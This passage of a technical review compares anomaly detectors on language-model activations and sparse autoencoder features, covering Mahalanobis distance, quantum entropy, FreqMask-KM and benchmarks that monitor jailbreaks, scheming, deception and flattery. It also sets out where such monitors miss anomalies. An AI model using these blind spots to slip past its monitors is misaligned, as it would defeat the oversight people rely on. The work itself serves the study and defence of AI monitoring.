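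LOF suits a reference set with several clusters, such as a mixture of mathematics, code and refusals, because it compares each point with its own neighbours. It has to store every reference activation and search them for each new input. With ordinary distances, it also ignores correlations between dimensions.

Mahalanobis distance and LOF are online scores. Johnston and colleagues' likelihood ratio is an offline score that fits one Gaussian distribution to the reference activations and another to the test activations, then compares how probable each test input is under the two. Their Gaussian mixture, also offline, starts from the same two distributions. It estimates how likely each test input is to belong to each distribution, refits both using those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the distributions stop changing. A mixture suits anomalies that form one compact group, but it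 can go wrong if the test inputs separate more clearly by some harmless difference, such as "yes" versus "no" answers.

The quantum entropy score looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the reference set would predict. It first whitens each test activation:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Whitening rescales the space so that reference activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the length of $z$ is the Mahalanobis distance. The method then finds the principal components $v_i$ of the whitened test data and computes a weighted sum:

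$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(v_i^\top z)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger for components with more variance. Equal weights would give the squared Mahalanobis distance, and putting all the weight on the largest component would give the squared distance along that component alone. The score lies between these extremes.

Quantum entropy helps detect a signal that would otherwise be lost among 4,096 dimensions. If half the test inputs are shifted by five standard deviations along one direction, the variance there rises from 1 to 7.25, and the score gives that direction extra weight. If only 1% are shifted, the variance rises to about 1.25, which is much harder to distinguish from chance variation. The score therefore works best when many of the test inputs share the same anomaly, as they do in the quirky data sets.

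### Average scores on Mistral 7B

EleutherAI published results for these methods in a 2024 blog post and in the 2025 paper by Johnston and colleagues. Both give average AUROCs over the quirky data sets for raw activations from Mistral 7B:

| Score | Setting | 2025 paper | 2024 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.871 |
| Mahalanobis distance, top principal components | Online | – | 0.796 |
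| Local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Gaussian mixture | Offline | 0.778 | – |

LOF does better than Mahalanobis distance in the 2025 figures but worse in the 2024 figures. The most likely explanation is that the paper's Mahalanobis average comes from single layers, while the other three figures for these two methods combine the scores from all layers. Johnston and colleagues' detailed results for Mistral give no combined Mahalanobis score on Addition, Hemisphere, Modular addition or Multiplication. Combining layers can make a large difference. On Addition, it raised the AUROC of LOF from 0.855 to 0.999.

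The single-layer averages allow a fairer comparison, and Mahalanobis distance does better on all four of these data sets. The gap is largest on Hemisphere (0.812 against 0.732) and only about 0.01 on Modular addition and Multiplication.

The same problem affects the offline methods. Quantum entropy's score of 0.936 combines layers, but the detailed results include no combined scores for the likelihood ratio. On single layers, quantum entropy still scores 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the likelihood ratio on Addition, Hemisphere, Modular addition, Multiplication and NLI. The Gaussian mixture's average may be low partly because it has no results for Modular addition and Multiplication, where the likelihood ratio did well.

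Performance also differed sharply between data sets, which the averages don't show. In EleutherAI's 2024 results, Mahalanobis distance reached at least 0.988 on seven of the ten data sets but did much worse on NLI, SciQ and Sentiment. On Sentiment, the main directions of variation at layer 16 separated positive from negative reviews but not Alice from Bob.

Changing the scoring rule rarely helps in difficult cases. Across data sets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97. Changing the measurements made more difference. Johnston and colleagues also used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if one attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on these estimated effects was only 0.60, and EleutherAI found that attribution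 did notably better than activations on NLI. But simply combining the two kinds of measurement did not improve average performance.

### A benchmark of alignment failures

The quirky models follow simple faulty rules, so results on them reveal little about the failures that worry developers of chat assistants. The MAAD benchmark covers seven such failures. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance on internal activations was the benchmark's strongest baseline overall.

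*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark called MOOD. It has the same four authors as MAAD and also covers seven kinds of failure, so it appears to be a later version of the same work. MOOD tests Mahalanobis distance only in combination with a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, so its results cannot confirm that the distance is the best detector on its own.

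Feng and colleagues trained their guard models on about 85,000 conversations that contain none of the seven failures. The failures are jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about software tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user. They fitted the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's final-layer activations on safe conversations only, and added it to the guard model's own score:

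$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, D(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations caught. The alarm threshold let through 99% of familiar safe conversations.

Adding the distance to a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B raised the average share of failures caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. An appendix gives 43.1% for the same combination without explaining the difference. The share caught rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks and from 37.1% to 47.7% for scheming, but only from zero to 1.8% for insecure code. Average detection improved by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points for all six base models tested. On five of the six, the distance helped more than perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text.

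The gain depended heavily on which model the activations came from. With last-token activations from the original Gemma model instead of the guard model, the combination caught only 39.4%, barely more than the guard model alone. Computing the distance requires no unsafe examples, but the guard model that supplied the useful activations was trained on them. Feng and colleagues suggest that training a model to separate safe from unsafe conversations gives the last token a richer representation of that distinction.

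They also measured false alarms on harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, and the combination flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average share of failures caught. So few were probably enough because English conversations vary little along the directions that distinguish them from Swahili. Variance depends on squared deviations, so a few distant examples can raise it considerably along those directions.

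## Scoring an input by its sparse autoencoder features

A detector can also score an input by its SAE features instead of its raw activations. Most features are off on any one input, so the score can depend on which features are active as well as on how strongly. Researchers have proposed several such scores, and a toy dictionary of six features is enough to show how they differ. Suppose three reference inputs activate the features {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, always at a value of 1:

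$$(1,1,0,0,0,0), \qquad (1,0,1,0,0,0), \qquad (0,1,1,0,0,0)$$

A real input has a separate list of feature values for each token, so the builder has to pick one token or combine several. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the response, while Suresh and colleagues average their score over a whole text.

### Counting features that normal inputs never activate

Johnston and colleagues compute the L0 distance by listing every feature that is active on at least one reference input, then counting the new input's active features that are not on the list. In the toy example, the list is {1,2,3}. The input {1,5,6} scores 2 because features 5 and 6 are new. The input {1,2,3} scores 0, although no reference input activates all three features together.

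The count also doesn't depend on how strongly features activate. A new feature that activates weakly adds as much as one that activates strongly, and an input that activates feature 1 at a hundred times its usual value still scores 0.

The scores of normal inputs depend heavily on the size of the reference set. A feature that is active on one normal input in 1,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 reference inputs, but less than a 1% chance of never appearing in 5,000. If a dictionary has 1,000 such features, a normal input activates one of them on average. These features alone would then give normal inputs an average score of about 0.6 with 500 reference inputs and about 0.007 with 5,000.

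A more thorough reference set has its own risk. A single input is enough to put a feature on the list, so one unnoticed anomaly in the reference data can hide later anomalies that use the same features.

### Measuring each feature against its own average

The diagonal Mahalanobis distance uses every feature and takes strength into account. The builder records each feature's mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ on the reference set, then adds up the squared deviations of the new input:

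$$D_{\text{diag}}(x)^2 = \sum_j \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

In the toy example, features 1 to 3 each have a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 2/9. Features 4 to 6 have zero variance, so the formula would divide by zero. One remedy is to add a small constant, such as 0.01, to every variance. Each reference input then has a squared distance of 2.9, and the input {1,5,6} has 204, of which features 5 and 6 contribute 200. With a constant of 0.1 they would contribute only 20, so the constant largely determines how much a new feature counts. If the builder dropped all features with zero variance, features 5 and 6 would contribute nothing.

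Because it ignores co-occurrence, the detector gives {1,2,3} a squared distance of 1.4, about half that of the reference inputs. It therefore ranks a combination that never occurs in the reference data as more normal than the data it was fitted on. Each of the three features is usually on, so an input with all three on is close to average in each feature taken separately. But every reference input has exactly one of the three off, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance takes this pattern into account. With the same constant of 0.01, it gives the reference inputs a squared distance of 1.9 and {1,2,3} a squared distance of 33.

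Using that regularity with a real dictionary would take a lot of memory and computation, though, because a full covariance matrix for 16,384 features has about 134 million distinct entries.

Rare features add a lot to this distance when they are active. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on a share $p$ of the reference inputs. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so it adds $(1-p)/p$ to the squared distance when it is active and $p/(1-p)$ when it is not. At $p = 0.01$, an active feature adds 99. At $p = 0.9$, a feature adds about 0.11 when active and 9 when inactive, so an input can also score highly because it lacks a feature that nearly all normal inputs have, which the L0 distance cannot detect.

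EleutherAI computed the L0 distance and the diagonal distance on features from layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. Both distances performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

### Combining rarity with reconstruction error

Suresh and colleagues expected unusual inputs to activate more features, to be harder for the SAE to reconstruct, or both. Their energy score adds a term for each:

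$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_j z_j \log\frac{1-p_j}{p_j}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, its median on the SAE's training data. In the second, $p_j$ is the share of training examples on which feature $j$ is active. The weight on each activation is the logarithm of the $(1-p)/p$ that appeared in the diagonal distance:

| Share of examples on which the feature is active | Added to the squared diagonal distance when active | Weight in the energy score |
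|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −2.20 |

The logarithm stops a single rare feature from dominating the total. It also makes the weight negative for any feature that is active more than half the time, so activating such a feature more strongly lowers the score. Few features in a sparse dictionary are that common, so activating more features usually raises the score. For example, if an average input activates 100 of 16,384 features, the average $p$ is about 0.006, which gives a weight of 5.1.

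At $p = 0$ the weight is infinite, so any activation of a feature that was always off in training gives the input an infinite score. The formula does not correct for this. A simple correction is to add half a count before computing the share, so that a feature active on $c$ of $n$ examples has $p = (c + 0.5)/(n + 1)$. A feature absent from a million training examples then has a weight of 14.5. The problem would be rare with a large training set but common if the builder estimated $p$ on a small reference set.

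The SAE's training data also determines what counts as normal, because $p$ and $s$ are estimated from it. The small GPT-2 model and its SAE were trained on the same clean stories, which had a mean score of 528, compared with 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an existing SAE trained on real chatbot conversations, so its frequencies reflect chat. With this SAE, the same kind of clean children's story had a mean score of 772. Anyone who wants a different definition of normal would have to re-estimate $p$ and $s$ on a suitable reference set.

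The two terms may be less balanced than intended. Suresh and colleagues say the two terms are on a similar scale, but the first term equals 1 for an input with a median reconstruction error, while the mean total score on clean stories was 528. Unless a few tokens had enormous errors, nearly all of the score must have come from the feature term.

When Suresh and colleagues retrained their SAE from three new random starting points, the distributions of energy scores barely changed, even though SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points learn different sets of features. The score adds up activity over the whole dictionary, so it doesn't depend on any particular feature being present or interpretable.

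### Using these scores with a top-k SAE

The energy score relies on the number of active features varying, so it doesn't suit a top-k SAE, which always activates $k$ features per token. With $k = 2$ in the toy dictionary, an input that would otherwise activate {1,5,6} keeps only its two strongest features, so it has as many active features as every reference input.

Suresh and colleagues also ruled out batch top-k SAEs, which fix the total number of active features over a batch of tokens. The number of active features for one token can vary, but it depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

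A top-k SAE can still be used to detect anomalies in other ways. The L0 distance works because it depends on which features are active, although it can't exceed $k$ for a single token. Content that doesn't fit into $k$ features may also raise the reconstruction error. The number of different features active over a whole text can grow too, since each token may activate a different set. That number also rises with the length of the text, so the texts compared should be equally long.

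### Distance to the nearest group of normal inputs

Chen and colleagues wanted to compare each input only with normal inputs of a similar kind. Their FreqMask-KM detector works as follows:

1. Compute the SAE features of every reference input, and group the inputs with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters and places a centre at the mean of each.
2. Count how often each feature is active over the whole reference set, and keep only the most frequent ones. This list is the mask, $M$.
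3. For a new input, find the nearest centre $\mu_c$ by straight-line distance over all features.
4. Add up the absolute differences from that centre over the masked features only, which gives the L1 distance:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \lvert z_j - \mu_{c,j} \rvert$$

They used between 50 and 200 clusters and masks of 25 to 400 of the 16,384 features. Fitting the detector requires no unsafe examples, but they chose the number of clusters and the mask size for each model by AUROC, which requires both safe and unsafe examples. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, enlarging the mask from 50 features to 200 raised the AUROC from 0.378 to 0.915. Someone with only safe data could not directly tell which mask was better.

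The toy example has a single cluster, whose centre has a value of 2/3 for each of features 1 to 3, and a mask that keeps those three features. The table gives all four scores for five inputs. The diagonal distance uses the constant 0.01. The energy score uses the half-count correction and assumes that every input has the median reconstruction error, which adds 1 to each energy score.

| Input | L0 distance | Squared diagonal distance | Energy score | Masked distance |
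|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, a reference input | 0 | 2.9 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 1.4 | −0.53 | 1.00 |
| {1,5,6} | 2 | 204.3 | 4.38 | 1.67 |
| {1,2,5,6} | 2 | 202.9 | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| {1,2}, at three times the usual strength | 0 | 48.8 | −2.06 | 5.33 |

The L0 distance uses only features that normal inputs never activate, while the frequency mask keeps the ones they activate most. The input {1,2,5,6} has two new features, but the mask removes both, so its masked distance is the same as that of a reference input. The masked distance of {1,5,6} is slightly higher, but only because features 2 and 3 are off. Tripling the strength of two familiar features raises the masked distance to four times that of a reference input but leaves the L0 distance at 0.

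Chen and colleagues present evidence that unsafe responses differ from safe ones mainly in how strongly features activate. Within each cluster, they listed the masked features active on more than half of the safe inputs and those active on more than half of the unsafe inputs. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. The median ratio across clusters was at least 0.94 for all six models, so the lists were almost identical.

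This evidence covers only part of the dictionary. The mask keeps features that are common in safe data, so unsafe inputs could still activate different rare features outside it. The comparison also misses differences below the 50% cut-off. On LLaMA3 8B, 329 of the 400 masked features were on neither list, and these would include any masked feature active on 5% of safe inputs and 45% of unsafe ones.

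### Local sparsity

The argument for using clusters depends on a property that Chen and colleagues call local sparsity. In an ordinary SAE, each input activates few features, but different inputs may activate different ones, so a large reference set can use most of the dictionary. Local sparsity also requires similar inputs to share their active features, so the total number of features active across a small neighbourhood of normal inputs should still be small.

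Clustering recovers some of the information about co-occurrence that the diagonal distance discards. Suppose the toy example has three more reference inputs, activating {4,5}, {4,6} and {5,6}. The reference set now uses all six features, but the original group of inputs uses only features 1 to 3 and the new group only 4 to 6. The input {1,5} takes one feature from each group. Its L0 distance is 0, and its diagonal Mahalanobis distance is the same as that of every reference input. With two clusters and all six features in the mask, however, its L1 distance to the nearest centre is 2.67, twice that of a reference input. Clustering doesn't help with {1,2,3}, whose features all belong to the same group.

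Chen and colleagues tested for this structure by counting the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance. On LLaMA3 8B, this took 72 components for the full set of SAE features and 22 within a typical cluster, using only the features most common there. The figures for GPT-oss 20B were 78 and 17.5. Clusters are therefore simpler than the full set, but most of the reduction comes before any clustering, since 72 components is already far fewer than the 16,384 SAE features.

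FreqMask-KM makes limited use of the local structure because all clusters share one mask. Chen and colleagues also tried a separate frequency mask for each cluster, which follows the idea of local sparsity more closely. Averaged over the five larger models, its AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.904 for the shared mask. Local sparsity may exist, but keeping each cluster's most frequent features is evidently a poor way to use it.

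Their learned variant, LearnedMask-LoRA, chooses the features differently. For each cluster, it learns which features the SAE needs in order to rebuild that cluster's activations, with a penalty for keeping too many. It then trains small corrections to the encoder and decoder, known as low-rank adapters, on the same cluster. A new input goes to its nearest cluster, and its score is the reconstruction error that remains with that cluster's features and corrections:

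$$s(x) = \lVert x - D_c(m_c \odot E_c(x)) \rVert_2$$

$E_c$ and $D_c$ are the corrected encoder and decoder, and multiplying by $m_c$ switches off the features outside the cluster's mask. In the main results, the researchers first rescaled the error so that the kinds of error common in normal data counted for less. They left out the adapters on Qwen 1.5B and GPT-oss 20B, where they made detection worse. Over the five larger models, the learned variant averaged 0.909 and FreqMask-KM averaged 0.904.

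### Why drop the rare features

Rare features can add enough noise to hide a clear signal. Chen and colleagues prove this with a constructed example. One feature is always active, with a value between 1 and 2 on safe inputs and between 3 and 4 on unsafe ones. A large number $D$ of other features activate at random, each with probability $D^{-1/2}$ and strength $D^{-1/8}$, regardless of whether the input is safe. A mask that keeps only the most frequent feature separates the two groups perfectly. Without a mask, the random activity adds up, and the AUROC falls towards 0.5 as $D$ grows. With 10,000 random features, it is about 0.66.

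The example works because the signal is in the most frequent feature. If it were in a feature that safe inputs rarely activate, the mask would remove it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can discard useful information.

### What the sample-size theorem guarantees

The same paper includes a theorem about how many safe examples FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal one that has the same SAE, number of clusters, mask size and threshold, but whose centres and mask come from unlimited safe data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new safe inputs on which they disagree is at most $\eta + L\varepsilon$, where

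$$\varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{\frac{2s}{n\pi}}\left(v + B\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4K}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of safe examples, $K$ is the number of clusters, $\pi$ is the share of safe inputs in the smallest cluster, and $s$ is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster. The constants $v$ and $B$ bound how far masked features can be from their centre, and $L$ bounds how densely safe scores are concentrated around the threshold. The remaining terms are clustering errors, where $\eta$ is the share of new safe inputs assigned to a different cluster and $\rho$ is the resulting error in the centres.

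The part of the bound that depends on $n$ shrinks as the square root of $n$ grows. If the other constants stay the same, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $s$, and the size of the dictionary doesn't enter. Dictionary size matters only for choosing the right mask, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{4d}{\delta}$$

where $d$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $\gamma$ is the difference in frequency between the least common feature in the mask and the most common one outside it. With 16,384 features, a gap of five percentage points and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 45,000 examples. Doubling the dictionary adds only about 2,200. A huge dictionary therefore need not make anomaly detection hopeless, which was the worry that motivated the theorem.

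The number of examples required depends far more on the gap than on the dictionary. For a gap of one percentage point, it rises to 1.1 million. Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors on about 165,000 examples, enough for a gap of 2.6 points. But frequencies range from 0 to 1, so the gaps between consecutive features among the 400 most frequent average at most a quarter of a point. A mask of 400 features is therefore unlikely to meet the condition. A slightly wrong mask may do little harm, because the features it confuses are about equally common, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

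The theorem also doesn't guarantee that unsafe inputs will receive high scores. It concerns only how well the detector learns the shape of the safe data, and an unsafe input can lie right next to a safe centre. It doesn't prove that the clustering errors shrink as data accumulates, and those errors may depend on the dictionary's size. It also assumes an SAE trained on separate data, whereas the SAEs in the experiments were trained on the same safe pool as the detectors. Chen and colleagues state most of these limits.

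### Anomalies that have no feature

An SAE learns features for patterns in its training data. If that data contains no anomalies, the dictionary may have no feature for whatever makes an anomaly different, and a score based on features may miss the anomaly. In the toy example, suppose an anomalous activation consists of features 1 and 2 plus a component in a new direction that the encoder does not respond to. The active features would be {1,2}, as they are for a reference input, and both the L0 distance and the masked distance would be normal.

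The missing component remains in the reconstruction error, however. The energy score and LearnedMask-LoRA both use that error, so they could detect the anomaly. But an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow layer also leaves a reconstruction error, and it is not obvious why a sparse one should work better. Normal activations have reconstruction errors too, which could easily hide a small new component.

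Another solution is to train the SAE on a mixture of trusted data and unlabelled data that may contain anomalies. The SAE may then learn features for the anomalies. Only the trusted data would determine which features count as normal, so the L0 distance could detect the anomalies. This works best when anomalies are frequent, since a feature that helps on one input in a million does almost nothing to reduce the average training loss. It also can't help with a failure that has not happened yet.

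Training the SAE on broad text is a partial substitute, because it gives the SAE features for many harmful subjects even if the reference set covers none of them. This may not help when the anomaly comes from later changes to the model. For example, the base-model SAEs of Johnston and colleagues could have features for names and arithmetic but none for a direction that fine-tuning created for Bob's rule.

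An anomalous input may also combine features that each appear in normal data. For example, normal data might include refusals to discuss explosives and step-by-step recipes for bread, and a harmful response could activate both the feature for explosives and the feature for step-by-step instructions. The L0 distance would be 0, and the diagonal distance would treat each feature separately. To detect the combination, a detector would have to use the relations between features, such as through a full covariance matrix, clusters, or transitions between layers, as Shaheen and Mendelson do.

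On all six models that Chen and colleagues tested, their supervised linear probe had at least as high an AUROC with features from SAEs trained only on safe data as with raw activations. The SAEs had therefore kept nearly all the information needed to tell these unsafe responses from safe ones. But their training data included refusals of harmful requests and harmless examples from the same collections as the unsafe ones, so the SAEs probably already had features for many of the subjects involved. An anomaly on a subject absent from the training data would be a harder test.

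## Whether sparse autoencoder features detect more than raw activations

Two studies have compared SAE features with raw activations. EleutherAI found that SAE features made almost no difference on the quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a score that already worked well on raw activations. Chen and colleagues found that switching to SAE features raised the AUROC of one safety detector by more than 0.1, but its score had worked badly on raw activations. This difference in baseline performance could explain why only the second study found a large gain.

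### Feature sets on Llama 3.1 8B

Johnston and colleagues ran online detectors on activations, SAE features and the outputs of a normalising flow, all from the same quirky models. A normalising flow is a trained function that maps activations onto a simple, known distribution. Unlike an SAE, it is invertible, so it loses no information. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the quirky data sets for all questions, for those on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, and for those on which their answers differ.

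| Features | Score | All questions | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| SAE features | L0 distance | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| SAE features | Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.689 |
| Flow outputs | Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | 0.744 | 0.710 |
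| Flow outputs | Density under the flow's own distribution | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.522 |

Apart from the last row, the averages range from 0.729 to 0.762, and raw activations have the highest. The rows don't all cover the same layers, so a gap of one or two hundredths is too small to rank them reliably. Still, SAE features show no sign of a general advantage. The diagonal distance did worst of these five on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

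An SAE could have helped by separating concepts or hurt by discarding part of each activation. The flow does neither, and it gave nearly the same result as the SAE, so either both effects were small on these data sets or they cancelled out.

The flow's last row illustrates a risk of borrowing features from another model. The flow's own distribution describes the activations of the base model, before fine-tuning. Scoring the quirky models' activations against that distribution gave an AUROC of only 0.581. Estimating a new mean and covariance from Alice's easy questions raised it to 0.737. EleutherAI inferred that either the fine-tuning or the prompts had shifted the activations, so the base model's distribution no longer described normal activations.

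With the new mean and covariance, the flow matched raw activations closely on each individual data set when both used the same layers. EleutherAI found this surprising, since a flow should change the distribution of activations considerably. But the Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by any invertible linear change of coordinates. If $y = Ax + b$, the covariance of $y$ is $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the matrix $A$ cancels:

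$$(y-\mu_y)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(y-\mu_y) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Therefore, only the nonlinear part of the flow can change the score. This would explain the match if the flow is close to linear over the narrow range of activations that the quirky questions produce.

Johnston and colleagues report no offline scores on SAE features. That combination is promising because quantum entropy, an offline score, reached 0.791 on Llama's raw activations.

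### Agreement between detectors

Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on activations with that of the L0 distance on SAE features for every data set and layer. The two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99. The researchers suggest that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions.

But this correlation is between the results of whole experiments, not the scores of individual inputs. Llama's results fall into two groups, with AUROCs near 1 on most arithmetic data sets and near 0.5 on many others. On Multiplication, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.936 over single layers and the L0 distance 0.999. On Hemisphere, they averaged 0.513 and 0.498. Any two detectors that succeed on the first group and fail on the second will have a correlation close to 1.

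The figure shows that SAE features also failed on the data sets where activations failed. We can't tell from the figure whether both detectors flag the same inputs. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.75 could miss different anomalies, in which case combining them might work better than using either one alone. Checking this would require correlating their scores input by input.

### Attribution features

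Attribution features, the estimated effects of replacing each attention head's output, agreed much less with activations, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the results. If $a'$ replaces a head's output $a$, the estimated change in the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" is:

$$\Delta \approx (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a\,(\ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a$ gives the effect of a small change in $a$, and one backward pass computes it for every head. Without this approximation, the researchers would have to rerun the model once per head. The detector receives one estimated effect for each head in a layer.

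Johnston and colleagues reasoned that when Alice and Bob disagree, some internal change may switch the model from Bob's answer to Alice's. They also tried a variant called probe shift, which estimates how much the same replacements would damage a probe that predicts the model's answers on trusted data.

In several combinations of model, data set and layer, activations did no better than chance while attribution features did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. EleutherAI found that attribution methods, especially probe shift, did substantially better on Llama's Sentiment data, where the model had learned Bob's rule but activation detectors failed. On Mistral's Hemisphere data, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.907 over single layers with probe shift and 0.812 with activations.

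Attribution features are a poor replacement for activations. On Llama, their average AUROC was 0.730 with the local outlier factor and 0.639 with the Mahalanobis distance, both lower than with activations. They also did worse on some data sets where activations did well. For example, on Modular addition with Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.677 with attribution features and 0.875 with activations.

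Attribution features and activations fail in different cases, but joining them into one vector didn't help, perhaps because the activations have far more dimensions. Each layer of these models has 32 attention heads and 4,096 activation dimensions, and every dimension contributes equally to the average squared Mahalanobis distance, so the attribution features would supply less than 1% of the total. Scoring the two separately and then combining the scores would avoid this imbalance.

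### Safety detection on five larger models

Chen and colleagues compared detectors on the five models in their study that have at least 8 billion parameters. The table gives each detector's average AUROC and the average of its true positive rates, which the paper reports separately for each model.

| Detector | Features | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Activations, through a trained network | 0.692 | 38% |
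| CVDD in SAE space | SAE features | 0.806 | – |
| One-class support vector machine | Activations | 0.858 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| FreqMask-KM | SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | SAE features | 0.909 | 62% |

CVDD (context vector data description) trains a small network to map safe activations close to one of several centres, then scores a new input by its distance to the nearest centre. The SAE version groups SAE features with k-means and uses the straight-line distance to the nearest centre. Chen and colleagues credit the change of representation for the rise from 0.692 to 0.806.

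But the SAE version also drops the trained network, which may explain the 0.114 gain. Such a network can make safe inputs look alike by discarding the information that distinguishes unsafe ones. Deep SVDD, a related method that maps all safe inputs towards a single centre, averaged an AUROC of 0.49, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893 on the same activations. A fairer test would run k-means directly on raw activations, but the published comparison doesn't include one. The gain is therefore weak evidence that SAE features themselves improve detection.

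The next increase, from 0.806 to 0.904, also has more than one cause, because FreqMask-KM both adds a frequency mask and replaces the straight-line distance with the L1 distance. To test the mask separately, Chen and colleagues removed it and chose the number of clusters again for each model. This unmasked detector averaged 0.860, so the mask accounts for about 0.044 of the increase. The other 0.054 must come from the distance, the clusters or their tuning.

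That average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Features in mask | AUROC with mask | AUROC without mask | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 100 | 0.762 | 0.776 | −0.014 |
| Ministral 8B | 200 | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.010 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 400 | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 400 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.001 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 50 | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.119 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 25 | 0.856 | 0.766 | 0.090 |

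Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more concepts in each activation, which makes the useful features harder to isolate without a mask. The evidence for this comes only from the two largest models, which also differ from the others in architecture and in how the researchers trained their SAEs.

On GPT-oss with 100 clusters, the AUROC was 0.875 when the mask kept the 50 most frequent features, 0.832 when it kept 100 and 0.748 when it kept 200. It stayed at 0.748 for every larger mask and with no mask. Including the features ranked roughly 51st to 200th by frequency therefore lowers the AUROC, while rarer features hardly affect it. In the constructed example that Chen and colleagues use to justify masking, by contrast, a huge number of rarer features drowns out the signal. On LLaMA3 and Qwen3, the AUROC also stops changing once the mask keeps 400 features, so a mask of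 that size gives almost the same result as no mask.

### Why a weak score gains more

The two-dimensional example of the Mahalanobis distance shows how a change of features can improve a weak anomaly score without improving a strong one. In that example, the diagonal distance was 2.83 for both (2, 2) and (2, −2), while the full distance was 2.05 for the first point and 8.94 for the second.

Now suppose a dictionary has one feature for each axis of the ellipse, along which the variances were 1.9 and 0.1, and ignore the ReLU. The points become (2.83, 0) and (0, 2.83), and the feature values are uncorrelated. The diagonal distance divides each value by that feature's own standard deviation:

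$$\frac{2.83}{\sqrt{1.9}} = 2.05, \qquad \frac{2.83}{\sqrt{0.1}} = 8.94$$

The diagonal distance on the features now equals the full distance on the original activations. The change does not improve the full distance, because it already accounted for the correlation.

Llama's results are consistent with this account. The diagonal distance on SAE features averaged 0.729, close to the 0.741 of the full distance on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues don't report the diagonal distance on raw activations, which would show whether SAE features improved the diagonal distance's performance.

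The example doesn't fully explain the gain in CVDD, because rotating the coordinates leaves straight-line distances unchanged. But an SAE's ReLU also sets weak responses to zero, which can remove small variations that would otherwise add up over thousands of dimensions.

Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger score on SAE features by replacing the L1 distance in FreqMask-KM with a Mahalanobis distance inside each cluster. The new score's AUROC averaged 0.830 over the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for a single Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, and was lower on every model except GPT-oss. They think the covariance estimates were poor because each had to come from a single cluster. On four of the five models, the strongest regularisation they tried worked best, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

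The remaining advantage of the best SAE detectors is too small to establish whether SAE features detect more than raw activations. LearnedMask-LoRA beat the Gaussian mixture by 0.006 in average AUROC and by about one percentage point in the share of unsafe inputs caught. FreqMask-KM beat the Mahalanobis distance by 0.011 in AUROC but caught about the same share of unsafe inputs.

Retraining the SAE changes the result by more than that. On LLaMA3, FreqMask-KM scored between 0.858 and 0.936 with four SAEs that differed in sparsity penalty and training length. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations scored 0.913, higher than FreqMask-KM with three of the four SAEs. On each of the four models in this test, the SAE used for the main results scored highest. The comparison favoured that SAE because the researchers kept the cluster count and mask size they had chosen for it when they tested the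 others.

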